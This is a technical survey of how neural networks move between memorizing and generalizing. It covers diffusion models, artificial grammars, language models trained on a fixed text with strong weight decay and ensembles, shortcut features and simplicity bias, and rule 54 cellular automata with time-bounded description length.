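Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that this agreement can end earlier. They trained 15 networks on different sets of 1,024 faces, and the networks' images began to diverge while the test loss was still falling. Some images took on features of the nearest training faces, but fewer than one in a thousand counted as copies under the usual test. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that their networks produced too many faces with common attributes before copying became widespread. Some memorization therefore occurs before copying, and a test that compares whole images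 can miss its beginning.

Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give a geometric account of what happens before copying begins. They assume that realistic images lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. They prove that a rough estimate of the score can be enough to find this surface and generate new points across it, and that this takes less data than learning how likely each image is.

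Learning such a surface differs from learning an abstract concept, such as a smile or a person's age, and the experiments on faces do not test for concepts. FID compares overall statistics and the copying test compares pixels, so a network could do well on both by recombining familiar shapes and textures. The random-features model goes through the same two stages when its inputs are pure Gaussian noise, which has no concepts to learn. The true score of these inputs is −y divided by a constant.

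Artificial grammars allow a more direct test, because a program can check whether each generated string follows the rules. In the grammars that Favero and colleagues used, each symbol expands into a short string of symbols, which expand in turn, over several levels. The rules govern neighbouring symbols at the lowest level and the whole string at the highest.

A network needs about 4,096 strings to learn all the rules of a grammar with three levels. A network trained on 16,384 strings produced mostly valid new strings before it began to copy its training data, while one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying. Favero and colleagues trained another network on 1,024 strings from a grammar with five levels, which requires about 10,000. It learned the lower-level rules first, but its errors on the two highest levels became rare only when it started copying. Stopping training earlier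 would have avoided the copies, but the network would not have learned the most abstract rules.

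## Language models trained on a fixed text with unlimited compute

Developers of language models have mostly avoided overfitting by training on more text. That may become harder, because web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute used for training grows about fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how good a model could be trained on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They keep the text fixed and vary the number of parameters, epochs and separately trained models.

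When compute is limited, a common rule is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and others derived this rule, known as the Chinchilla rule, in 2022. For 200 million tokens, it gives a model of 10 million parameters. The largest model Kim and colleagues trained has 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many.

A model of that size has more than enough capacity to memorize the text. If it can store 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues measured in much smaller models, it could hold about 5 billion bits. Compressed with a good language model, the text takes up about 1 billion bits, or just under 5 bits per token.

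### When more epochs and parameters stop helping

Kim and colleagues began by training a 300-million-parameter model with the usual weight decay of 0.1. Repeating the text lowered the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) at first, but after too many epochs the validation loss rose, even though the training loss kept falling.

They then tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate separately for each model size. A tenfold increase in parameters improved the validation loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss was 3.75, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 2.4% for the correct next token.

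The largest model's unusual shape may also have contributed to its poor result, since it had only 16 layers while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. But when all the models were trained for four epochs, the larger ones had lower training loss and higher validation loss, as expected from overfitting.

### Raising weight decay with model size

Next, Kim and colleagues also tuned weight decay. For each size, they changed one setting at a time until no single change lowered the validation loss.

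| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

The two largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight with no gradient halves in about 220 steps if the decay is 3.2, and in about 6,900 steps if it is the usual 0.1. The largest model trains for about 6,400 steps, so at the usual setting such a weight would not halve before training ends.

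With these settings the loss fell steadily as models grew, much as theory predicts for regression with a well-tuned penalty. The fitted law is

L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. It gives 3.47 for the largest model. However large the model, the predicted loss never falls below 3.43. This floor is an extrapolation from a curve with three adjustable numbers and only four models, though it moved by at most 0.02 when the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds.

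Kim and colleagues had to tune each model size separately. When they used the 150-million-parameter model's weight decay of 0.8 for all sizes, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. Larger models also did best with fewer epochs, so repeating the text more times did not always help, even with unlimited compute.

Dropout and input masking can also prevent overfitting, as stronger weight decay does. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. With the default weight decay of 0.1, validation loss began to rise after about 28 epochs. Raising the decay to 0.5, adding dropout, and hiding a random 30% of the input tokens each prevented this. Dropout in the feed-forward layers gave the best average score on six benchmarks, 51.3%, against 50.0% for stronger weight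 decay and 46.8% for the default.

Masking can also add to the benefit of weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained strongly regularized models to predict the next token from both the complete text and a version with random parts masked. With 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data. They also prove, for a simplified model of text, that masking makes a network rely less on details that identify one passage and more on patterns that recur in others.

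### Averaging models that overfit

Unlimited compute also makes it possible to train many models instead of one large one. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, each with different starting weights and a different order of the text, and combined them into an ensemble by averaging their logits for each possible next token. An ensemble of three models had a loss below 3.43, the estimated floor for a single model of any size. The fitted floor for an ensemble with unlimited members was 3.34.

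These members used the settings that were best for a single model. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the floor to 3.27. A single model trained this way had a higher loss than the best single model of that size (3.71 versus 3.57), but eight of them together reached 3.32.

The arithmetic of averaging explains how worse members can make a better ensemble. For each possible next token, take the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, and let Z be the sum of these means over all tokens. Averaging the logits amounts to dividing each mean by Z, so

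ensemble loss = average loss of the members − ln(1/Z).

If the members agree completely, Z is 1 and the ensemble gains nothing. The more they disagree, the smaller Z becomes. Suppose two models both give the correct token 50% probability. One gives 49% to a wrong token and 1% to another, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means are 0.5, 0.07 and 0.07, so Z is 0.64 and the ensemble gives the correct token 78%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.25.

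Extra overfitting therefore helps an ensemble when it increases disagreement among the members by more than it raises their own loss. In the 300-million-parameter models, overfitting raised that loss by 0.14, while averaging eight models lowered the loss by 0.39.

It is less clear what the members disagree about. Kim and colleagues draw on a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which data contain several features that are each enough for most predictions. A single network tends to learn only one, and members that overfit more might learn different ones. A simpler possibility is that memorized details cause each member to make errors on different tokens, and these errors cancel. Attri and Guth's image networks, for example, disagreed on new photographs after memorizing the same random labels. The ensemble results fit both explanations.

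The members of an ensemble have to learn independently. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as a single system, the loss was only 0.02 lower than for one model. More overfitting does not always help, since halving the weight decay did not improve ensembles of the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Larger ensembles of larger models did better. Extrapolating both the number of members and their size to infinity gives an estimated minimum loss of 3.17. The standard method would need about a billion tokens, 5.17 times as much text, to reach that loss. This estimate relies on an extrapolation from extrapolated values, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models reduced the amount of text needed by a factor of 3.75.

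### Putting an ensemble into one small model

An ensemble of eight models uses eight times as much compute per prediction as a single member. Distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the output of an existing one (the teacher), can avoid this extra compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with the members of an eight-model ensemble, mixed nine parts of it with one part of the original training text, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, which preserved 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of the same size.

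| Model or ensemble | Validation loss | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with weight decay 0.1 | 3.75 | Measured |
| Best ordinary model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 | Measured |
| Single model of unlimited size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Distilled model with 300 million parameters | 3.36 | Measured |
| Eight models with 300 million parameters each | 3.32 | Measured |
| Unlimited number of 300-million models | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
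| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The distilled model did better than the best result predicted for ordinary training at any model size. A network with 300 million parameters can therefore hold a much better solution than ordinary training finds from the same text, so its size did not limit its performance under ordinary training.

Even a teacher of the same size helped. A single model with a loss of 3.71 generated text for a student, whose loss was about 3.44 when it trained on both the generated and original text, and 4.07 when it trained on the generated text alone. Generated text adds distinct tokens, but all its information about language comes from the original 200 million tokens.

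### What strong weight decay costs

Kim and colleagues searched for the best weight decay at each size, which takes many training runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead derived a formula for the cost of repetition. They started from the Chinchilla law, which predicts the loss for text that a model sees only once:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

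Here E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters N, and the third is the cost of training on too few tokens D. Fitted to single-epoch runs and then applied to repeated text, the law predicted losses that were too low. The simplest version of their correction counts the repeated tokens in D but adds a penalty,

P × R × N / U,

where R is the number of extra epochs and U the number of distinct tokens. The overfitting coefficient P measures how badly a particular way of training tolerates repetition.

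Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. By this formula, a model can train for more than three times as many extra epochs with the same penalty. But strong weight decay also raised the loss at every compute budget when models saw the text only once, so it is worthwhile only when overfitting would raise the loss by more.

To test the prediction, Lovelace and colleagues used a more flexible version of the law to choose the model size and number of epochs for each budget, then trained those models. The table gives the models' perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), where lower is better.

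| Distinct tokens | Training compute (operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10 × 10¹⁸ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10 × 10¹⁸ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 30 × 10¹⁸ | 16.63 with decay 1.0; 18.16 with 0.1 | |

With 250 million tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations made the model worse under the usual weight decay but better under strong weight decay. More compute on a fixed text therefore need not lead to overfitting if regularization increases too. The best weight decay was higher for larger compute budgets and for smaller amounts of text, consistent with the settings that Kim and colleagues found by search.

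Xu and colleagues describe a different quantity, the lowest loss at each model size after tuning. In the Chinchilla law, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it helped large models more, because small ones could not make full use of it. A law in which the effect of extra text depends on model size predicted held-out results with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. It also fitted the results of Kim and colleagues better.

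These laws are more reliable within the tested range than when extrapolated to unlimited text and model size. In that limit, the fit by Xu and colleagues gives a loss of 0.31, while those by Kim and colleagues give 1.89 to 1.96. Both teams used text from the same web collection, and differences in training are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Batch size and training time

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that the best number of epochs also depends on the batch size. Min trained models on a billion distinct tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. Batches of about 64 sequences worked best, whereas developers of similar models typically use 512 to 2,048. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the batch from 512 to 64 sequences lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of epochs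 from 8 to 20.

Small batches give noisier estimates of the gradient, and the noise probably acts as regularization. But with only 16 sequences, the training loss fell further while the validation loss got worse, so the extra updates eventually caused overfitting.

With a batch size of 64 sequences, a weight decay of 0.3 remained the best throughout training. Kim and colleagues used the same batch size and a similar ratio of parameters to tokens for their 300-million-parameter model, but needed a weight decay of 1.6. One possible reason is that they repeated the text in the same order every epoch, while Min reshuffled it. The right amount of weight decay seems to depend on how much regularization the rest of the training procedure provides.

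Smaller batches also require more updates, which must run one after another, so even unlimited hardware can't entirely remove the delay. Min extrapolated that near-optimal training of a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion distinct tokens would take 214 epochs and 22.6 years on 6,144 processors, though this estimate is far outside the tested range. In the experiments, larger batches did better under short deadlines, while smaller batches on fewer processors reached a lower loss when given more time.

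### Grokking during pretraining

All these experiments repeat the text many times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next token. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for late generalization in this setting by studying ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training.

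Li and colleagues counted a training passage as memorized once its loss had become low and stayed low. They then matched groups of memorized passages with similar questions on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model learned later. They call this local grokking because the model generalizes on different groups at different times.

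OLMoE is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain many small subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. After the loss on a group of passages levelled off, the model used increasingly similar sets of subnetworks for different passages in the group. This similarity closely tracked benchmark accuracy, but with so few saved versions of the model, any two quantities that change steadily during training would be strongly correlated.

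The evidence for grokking in language models is weaker than in modular arithmetic. A low loss on a passage can result from generalization, and Li and colleagues note that the loss may level off before the model has seen the passage. They also focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently, which makes a late rise in accuracy more likely to appear. Finally, they fine-tuned each saved version of the model before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the results may therefore not reflect pretraining alone.

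Muckatira and colleagues tested small models without fine-tuning, using pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They divided the pairs by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical patterns, models usually reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps earlier than on the new ones.

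Dividing the same pairs at random did not reproduce the delay, so group size cannot explain it. But phrases that occur in the training text probably contain words that are more common, which could make them easier whether or not the models had seen those exact phrases. The five patterns also came from a set of 67, after the researchers removed those that models learned too early or too late and one that showed no delay. The result is evidence that models gradually extend some grammatical knowledge from familiar phrases to new ones, but it does not show that they first memorized the phrases and then found a rule.

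### Better prediction and compact concepts

A lower validation loss means that a model can describe new text in fewer bits, but the loss doesn't measure how many bits it takes to describe the model itself. For example, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each predicted better than one such model, but it has five times as many parameters. Distillation preserved much of an ensemble's advantage in a far smaller network, but even that network's 300 million parameters could contain many memorized details alongside general rules.

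Muckatira and colleagues examined their models' internal activity more directly. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the activity for the ungrammatical sentence from that for the grammatical one. They calculated the effective rank of these differences, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 10 if it is spread equally over ten directions.

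As the models learned the grammatical patterns, they needed fewer bits to encode the unfamiliar phrases, but the effective rank rose, meaning that the internal differences became more spread out. The rise does not prove that the grammatical concept itself became less compact, because the researchers subtracted the average difference before calculating the rank. That step removes whatever all the pairs have in common, including any single shared direction for "grammatical". The remaining differences may largely reflect the particular words in each sentence.

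## Shortcut features: how the amount of data selects what is learned

Besides memorizing examples, a network can miss the intended rule by learning a shortcut, a simpler rule that usually gives the same answers on the training data. For example, a classifier may recognize water birds by the water behind them. Simplicity bias makes shortcuts likely, but whether a network learns one also depends on the amount of training data.

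### Simple functions from random weights

Part of this bias exists before training. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured it by giving a small network random weights and recording which function it computed. The network had seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such strings. The network can express almost all of these functions.

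The researchers drew up to 10 billion sets of random weights. Some functions came up many times, whereas the same one would almost never come up twice if all functions were equally likely. All the common functions were simple, meaning that their strings of answers contained few distinct patterns and were easy to compress. The frequencies fit a law under which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest are about 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

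Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that such a bias exists in the simplest possible network, which multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations. If each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, the number of combinations for which the network outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Only one function outputs 1 for no combination, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one combination, and they share another 1/128. Far more functions output 1 for half of the combinations, so each of them is much less likely on average. The researchers also proved that, in very wide networks, adding layers of a common type strengthens this bias toward functions that give most combinations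 the same output.

### What happens when the bias is weaker

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this bias, without changing the network's size or the amount of data, to test whether it helps trained networks generalize. They used a ten-layer network for the same seven-input problem and changed only the scale of the random starting weights. When these weights are large, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its bias toward simple functions weakens.

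They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner with no preference among them does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the chaotic network made many more test errors than the strongly biased network, which had small starting weights. The chaotic network usually settled on a function more complex than the target, while the strongly biased network usually settled on a simpler one. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

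Even the chaotic network gives the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This is not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias, then all of them together have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. The network with small starting weights came close to this. If α were 0.5, functions of 100 bits would together be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as likely as functions of 50 bits, a bias that training on a limited set of examples can't overcome.

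Larger starting weights also worsened test results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. This evidence is less direct because Mingard and colleagues could not do the full calculation for such large systems.

A strong simplicity bias does not suit every task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces the bias to the simple function that most networks apply to each unit's output, and describes a method for learning a replacement function. On image classification, the best replacements were almost identical to the standard functions. On tabular data and tasks where a shortcut was available, replacements that favoured more complex functions did better.

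### When a more complex feature is worth its cost

Marty and colleagues use description length to predict which feature a network will rely on. In their account, a learner chooses the model p with the smallest value of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the excess prediction cost, meaning the average number of bits per label that the model needs beyond the best possible prediction.

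Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has to classify images of digits and can use one of three features. A colour shortcut takes 500 bits to describe, plus 0.4 extra bits per example. The shape of the digit takes 5,000 bits, plus 0.1 per example. A set of memorized watermarks takes 50,000 bits but no extra bits per example, because it predicts as well as possible. The table gives the total in bits.

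| Training examples | Colour | Digit shape | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,100 | 50,000 |
| 15,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,500 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| 450,000 | 180,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,500 | 105,000 | 50,000 |

The learner uses colour up to 15,000 examples, digit shape from there to 450,000, and watermarks beyond that. The number of examples at each switch is the difference in description length between the two features, divided by the difference in their excess bits per example. For the switch from colour to shape, this is 4,500 / 0.3 = 15,000. Below about 830 examples, a plain list of the labels, at one bit each, would be shorter than an encoding that uses any of the three features.

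If shape is the only one of the three features that still works on images from other sources, the network is reliable only when the amount of training data falls between the two switches. A more complex shape feature would raise the lower limit of this range, and a larger set of watermarks would raise the upper limit.

### The coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether the handwritten digit in an image was at least 5. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units. They varied the number of training images and kept the network design and settings the same. They stopped each run when its loss no longer improved, so the number of training steps could also vary.

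They tested the two switches on separate versions of the data. In the first, the digit's shape always indicated the correct label, while its colour did so in 75% of images. Encoding the labels using colour alone takes about 0.81 bits per label. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

In the second version, 15% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that relied on shape could match at most 85% of them. Red stood for the higher digits and green for the lower ones in half of the images, and the colours had the opposite meaning in the other half, so colour alone was useless. A black-and-white pattern along the right edge showed which half an image belonged to, and each half had its own set of 50 patterns. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine pattern and colour to predict every label, including the wrong ones.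 Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the patterns when they had many images. The memorized patterns would not help on images with new patterns.

To estimate L(p) for each feature, the researchers shuffled all the other features so that only that one still correlated with the label, then used prequential coding, the method that Yang and colleagues applied to whole networks. To find which feature a trained network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

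Repeating the comparison with colours and digits of varying reliability and pattern sets of different sizes gave a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. As predicted, a larger set of patterns delayed the switch away from shape, and less reliable colours made networks switch away from colour sooner. The switches were more gradual than in the theory. Networks used both features around each switching point, whereas the idealized learner changes directly from one to the other.

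This way of measuring description length counts a feature as simple if the network can learn it from few examples, so the predictions do not rest on an independent standard of simplicity. The experiment shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature on its own predicts which feature it relies on when several are available. This result is useful, but it comes from small networks and from features that the researchers could cleanly separate.

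### Too little data and too much

More data is the usual remedy for a shortcut, and it often works because a crude feature's errors add up as examples accumulate. But past the second switch, more examples of the same type favour a cue that is complex, highly predictive and useless elsewhere. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can act as regularization, because such a cue then improves prediction too little to justify its complexity.

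Real datasets contain cues like these patterns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks trained to detect pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-rays. The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. A million more X-rays from the same hospitals would make the tokens easier to learn, while X-rays from many more hospitals would add tokens to memorize and make signs of the disease relatively more useful.

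### A feature that networks ignore

If a shortcut never fails on the training data, relying on it adds no loss, so no amount of similar data should make a network give it up. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, created this situation by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph in each of 50,000 training images. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half of the image was enough to tell the two classes apart.

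Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Randomizing the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while randomizing the photographs did not change it. The networks could learn the harder feature, since one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it had to classify the photographs alone. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reproduced the result, with accuracy of about 48% when the digits were randomized and 99.9% when the photographs were.

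Shah and colleagues found the same preference when the simple feature was less reliable. In one experiment, each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number gave the right class 95% of the time. Any one of the other 49 numbers gave the right class every time, but the two classes alternated across seven bands of its values, so a network needed several thresholds to use it. Networks trained without the first number learned to use the bands and scored 100%. Networks trained with the first number relied on it alone and scored about 95% on new examples.

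Their training accuracy, however, was between 98.4% and 99.9%. The simple rule alone cannot account for that, so the networks seem to have kept it and memorized many of its exceptions, even though the banded rule fit the same data without exceptions. A learner that always finds the shortest description would not do this, unless the banded rule required a very long description in these networks.

Larger networks, weight decay and dropout did not remove the preference. Averaging several networks did not help either, because none of them used the complex features, whereas the ensembles of language models that Kim and colleagues trained did better than their individual members.

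### Whether the neglected feature is still inside

A feature that has no effect on a network's answers may still be present in its internal activity. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reran the digit-and-photograph experiment with a small four-layer network and looked for information about the photographs in its middle layers. Yunis trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to tell cars from trucks. Given the combined activity of five networks that relied on the digits, the probe was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

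So the middle layers still carry some information about the photographs. But the figure is weak evidence that the networks had learned what a car looks like, because the probe may have learned part of the distinction itself from the image information left in those layers. Yunis warns that the absolute numbers are probably too high, since the probe was almost as large as the original network.

He also trained a series of networks and prevented each one from using the strongest directions in the weights of its predecessors. In the first network, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for zero and one. Later networks could not use the digits as easily and began to rely on the photographs. Swapping cars and trucks changed nothing at first but eventually caused errors on more than 60% of images. The probe's accuracy rose only to 69.3%, and overall test accuracy fell.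 The method failed on larger image networks.

Earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues found much clearer traces of the harder feature when the shortcut was slightly unreliable. They used similar two-part images and varied how often the top half matched the label. When it always matched, their networks misclassified every image with mismatched halves. When it matched 99% of the time, a probe could read the harder feature from the last layers almost as accurately as a network trained on that feature alone. If the shortcut fails on one image in a hundred, encoding the labels given the shortcut takes about 0.08 bits per label instead of zero, or roughly 4,000 bits over 50,000 images. That may be enough to make a second feature worth learning.

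*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) suggests how a few exceptions to the shortcut can push a network towards the other feature during training. Once the network can use the shortcut to predict most examples confidently, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the exceptions make up a larger share of it.

Networks do seem to lose some information when the shortcut is perfect and much simpler. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), retraining only the last layer on data without the shortcut raised accuracy on the photographs from 49.2% to 68.1%, well short of the 87.8% baseline. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports signs that training can erase features already present in the random starting weights.

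Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on photographs of water birds and other birds in which the background always matched the type of bird. The network learned to tell the birds apart well, even though it also relied on the background. It was right only 38.4% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background, but when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy was 94% or higher for both types of bird. However, the network had already trained on ImageNet, so it had probably learned a good deal about birds before training on these photographs.

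### Simple for a network and simple for a person

People have a simplicity bias too. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs had two versions each of wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight possible bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. By the third of five blocks, 47.6% of the participants who saw the bugs in random order were using only the one-feature rule, and another 25.4% had also learned the exceptions.

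The researchers trained a separate small network on each participant's sequence of 240 bugs, and the networks went through stages similar to the participants'. Both people and networks learned the exceptions more often when the exceptions became more frequent during training. At the end, 65.3% of people in this condition followed the full rule, compared with 44.4% when the order was random and 19.4% when the exceptions came mostly at the start. For networks, the figures were 51.4%, 41.3% and 29.2%. All three conditions used each bug equally often, so the order of the data made the difference. The formula used by Marty and colleagues depends on the number of examples and not on their order, so it does not capture this effect.

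The networks match people partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to fit human accuracy. More importantly, they gave the networks the three features ready-made. With photographs, people and networks may both favor the simplest rule available and still learn different rules, because the same features are not simple for both.

Description length depends on what the learner can already do. An untrained network that receives pixel values can detect a digit's colour with a weighted sum, but it needs many examples to learn the digit's shape. An adult recognizes the shape at once, so a rule based on it takes few additional bits. Training a network on other images first can also shorten the description of a shape-based rule, as it probably did for the birds.

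However, familiarity with birds did not stop that network from using the background. People also know what the labels are supposed to mean, and that a water bird is still a water bird when it walks onto land. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that because evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, a trivial solution probably relies on something superficial. A network trained only on photographs and labels isn't given any of this information. If every water bird in its training data has water behind it, the bird and the background fit the labels equally well, and the background is easier to learn.

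## Cellular automata: what a predictor learns when it cannot simulate

Description length measures the bits needed to state a rule but not the time needed to apply it. Some short rules take so many steps to apply that a predictor with little compute does better with a longer description that gives an answer sooner. Cellular automata are useful for studying this trade-off because an eight-bit rule can produce moving patterns that collide and create new ones.

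An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. All cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a list of eight new values defines a rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule's number is its list read as a binary number. Under rule 54, a 0 becomes 1 if at least one neighbour is 1, and a 1 stays 1 only if both neighbours are 0.

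Here are two steps of rule 54. The row continues in the same way on both sides.

```
Step 0   1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0|1 0|1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0
Step 1   1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
Step 2   0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0|1 0|1 1 1 0 1 1
```

The ninth cell starts as 1 between two 0s, so it stays 1. The tenth is a 0 next to a 1, so it becomes 1. The eleventh is a 1 next to another 1, so it becomes 0.

The block 1000 repeats on the left, and the block 1110 repeats on the right. Both are the same background at different moments, since a row of 1000s becomes a shifted row of 1110s after one step and returns to its starting state after four. The two cells between the vertical bars are the border between these regions. After two steps, the same arrangement reappears two cells further right. Researchers call a travelling pattern like this a glider.

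Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh (2014), in *Complete Characterization of Structure of Rule 54*, list four basic gliders. Two move one cell per step in opposite directions, and the other two stay in place and repeat every four steps. When two moving gliders meet, they can leave a stationary one behind, and the spacing between them determines which kind. A moving glider that hits a pair of stationary ones can create a glider gun, which repeats every 32 steps and continually emits new gliders.

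### Applying the rule or tracking the gliders

Suppose a predictor has to work out what a row of 2,000 cells will look like after 1,000 steps. It can apply the rule 1,000 times, which takes a few lines of code and 2 million cell updates. If the row contains only the glider shown above, a predictor that has learned how the glider moves can instead add 1,000 to the glider's position. The background repeats every four steps, so it will look the same after 1,000 steps. Apart from reading the row and writing out the answer, this method takes one addition instead of 2 million updates.

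This second method needs a longer program, because it has to describe the background, the forms each glider takes and the result of every kind of collision. It makes mistakes when a row contains a pattern the program doesn't describe. But its compute depends on the number of gliders and collisions instead of the number of cells times the number of steps.

A list of gliders works for rows the predictor has never seen, unlike the table of stored answers in modular division. Like the rule, it is a compact abstraction. It is longer than the rule but far smaller than a table of every possible row, which would need 2⁶⁴ entries for 64 cells.

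There may be no method that is both fast and exact for every starting row. Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* that a related automaton, rule 110, can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row. A general shortcut for predicting rule 110 would therefore also be a shortcut for other computations. According to *Simplified Game of Life* (2020), it was still only a conjecture that rule 54 is universal in this sense.

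### Structure and randomness for a limited predictor

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit to description length. Let X be random data and |P| the length in bits of a program P that assigns a probability to every possible value of X. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E stands for the average over the data. The two parts of this minimum get separate names:

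S_T(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity,

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy.

Epiplexity is the structural information, in bits, that a predictor with limited compute can extract from data. Time-bounded entropy is the information that remains unpredictable to that predictor. This entropy is averaged over everything the source could produce, so the predictor gains nothing by storing the random details of one sample, and epiplexity does not include them.

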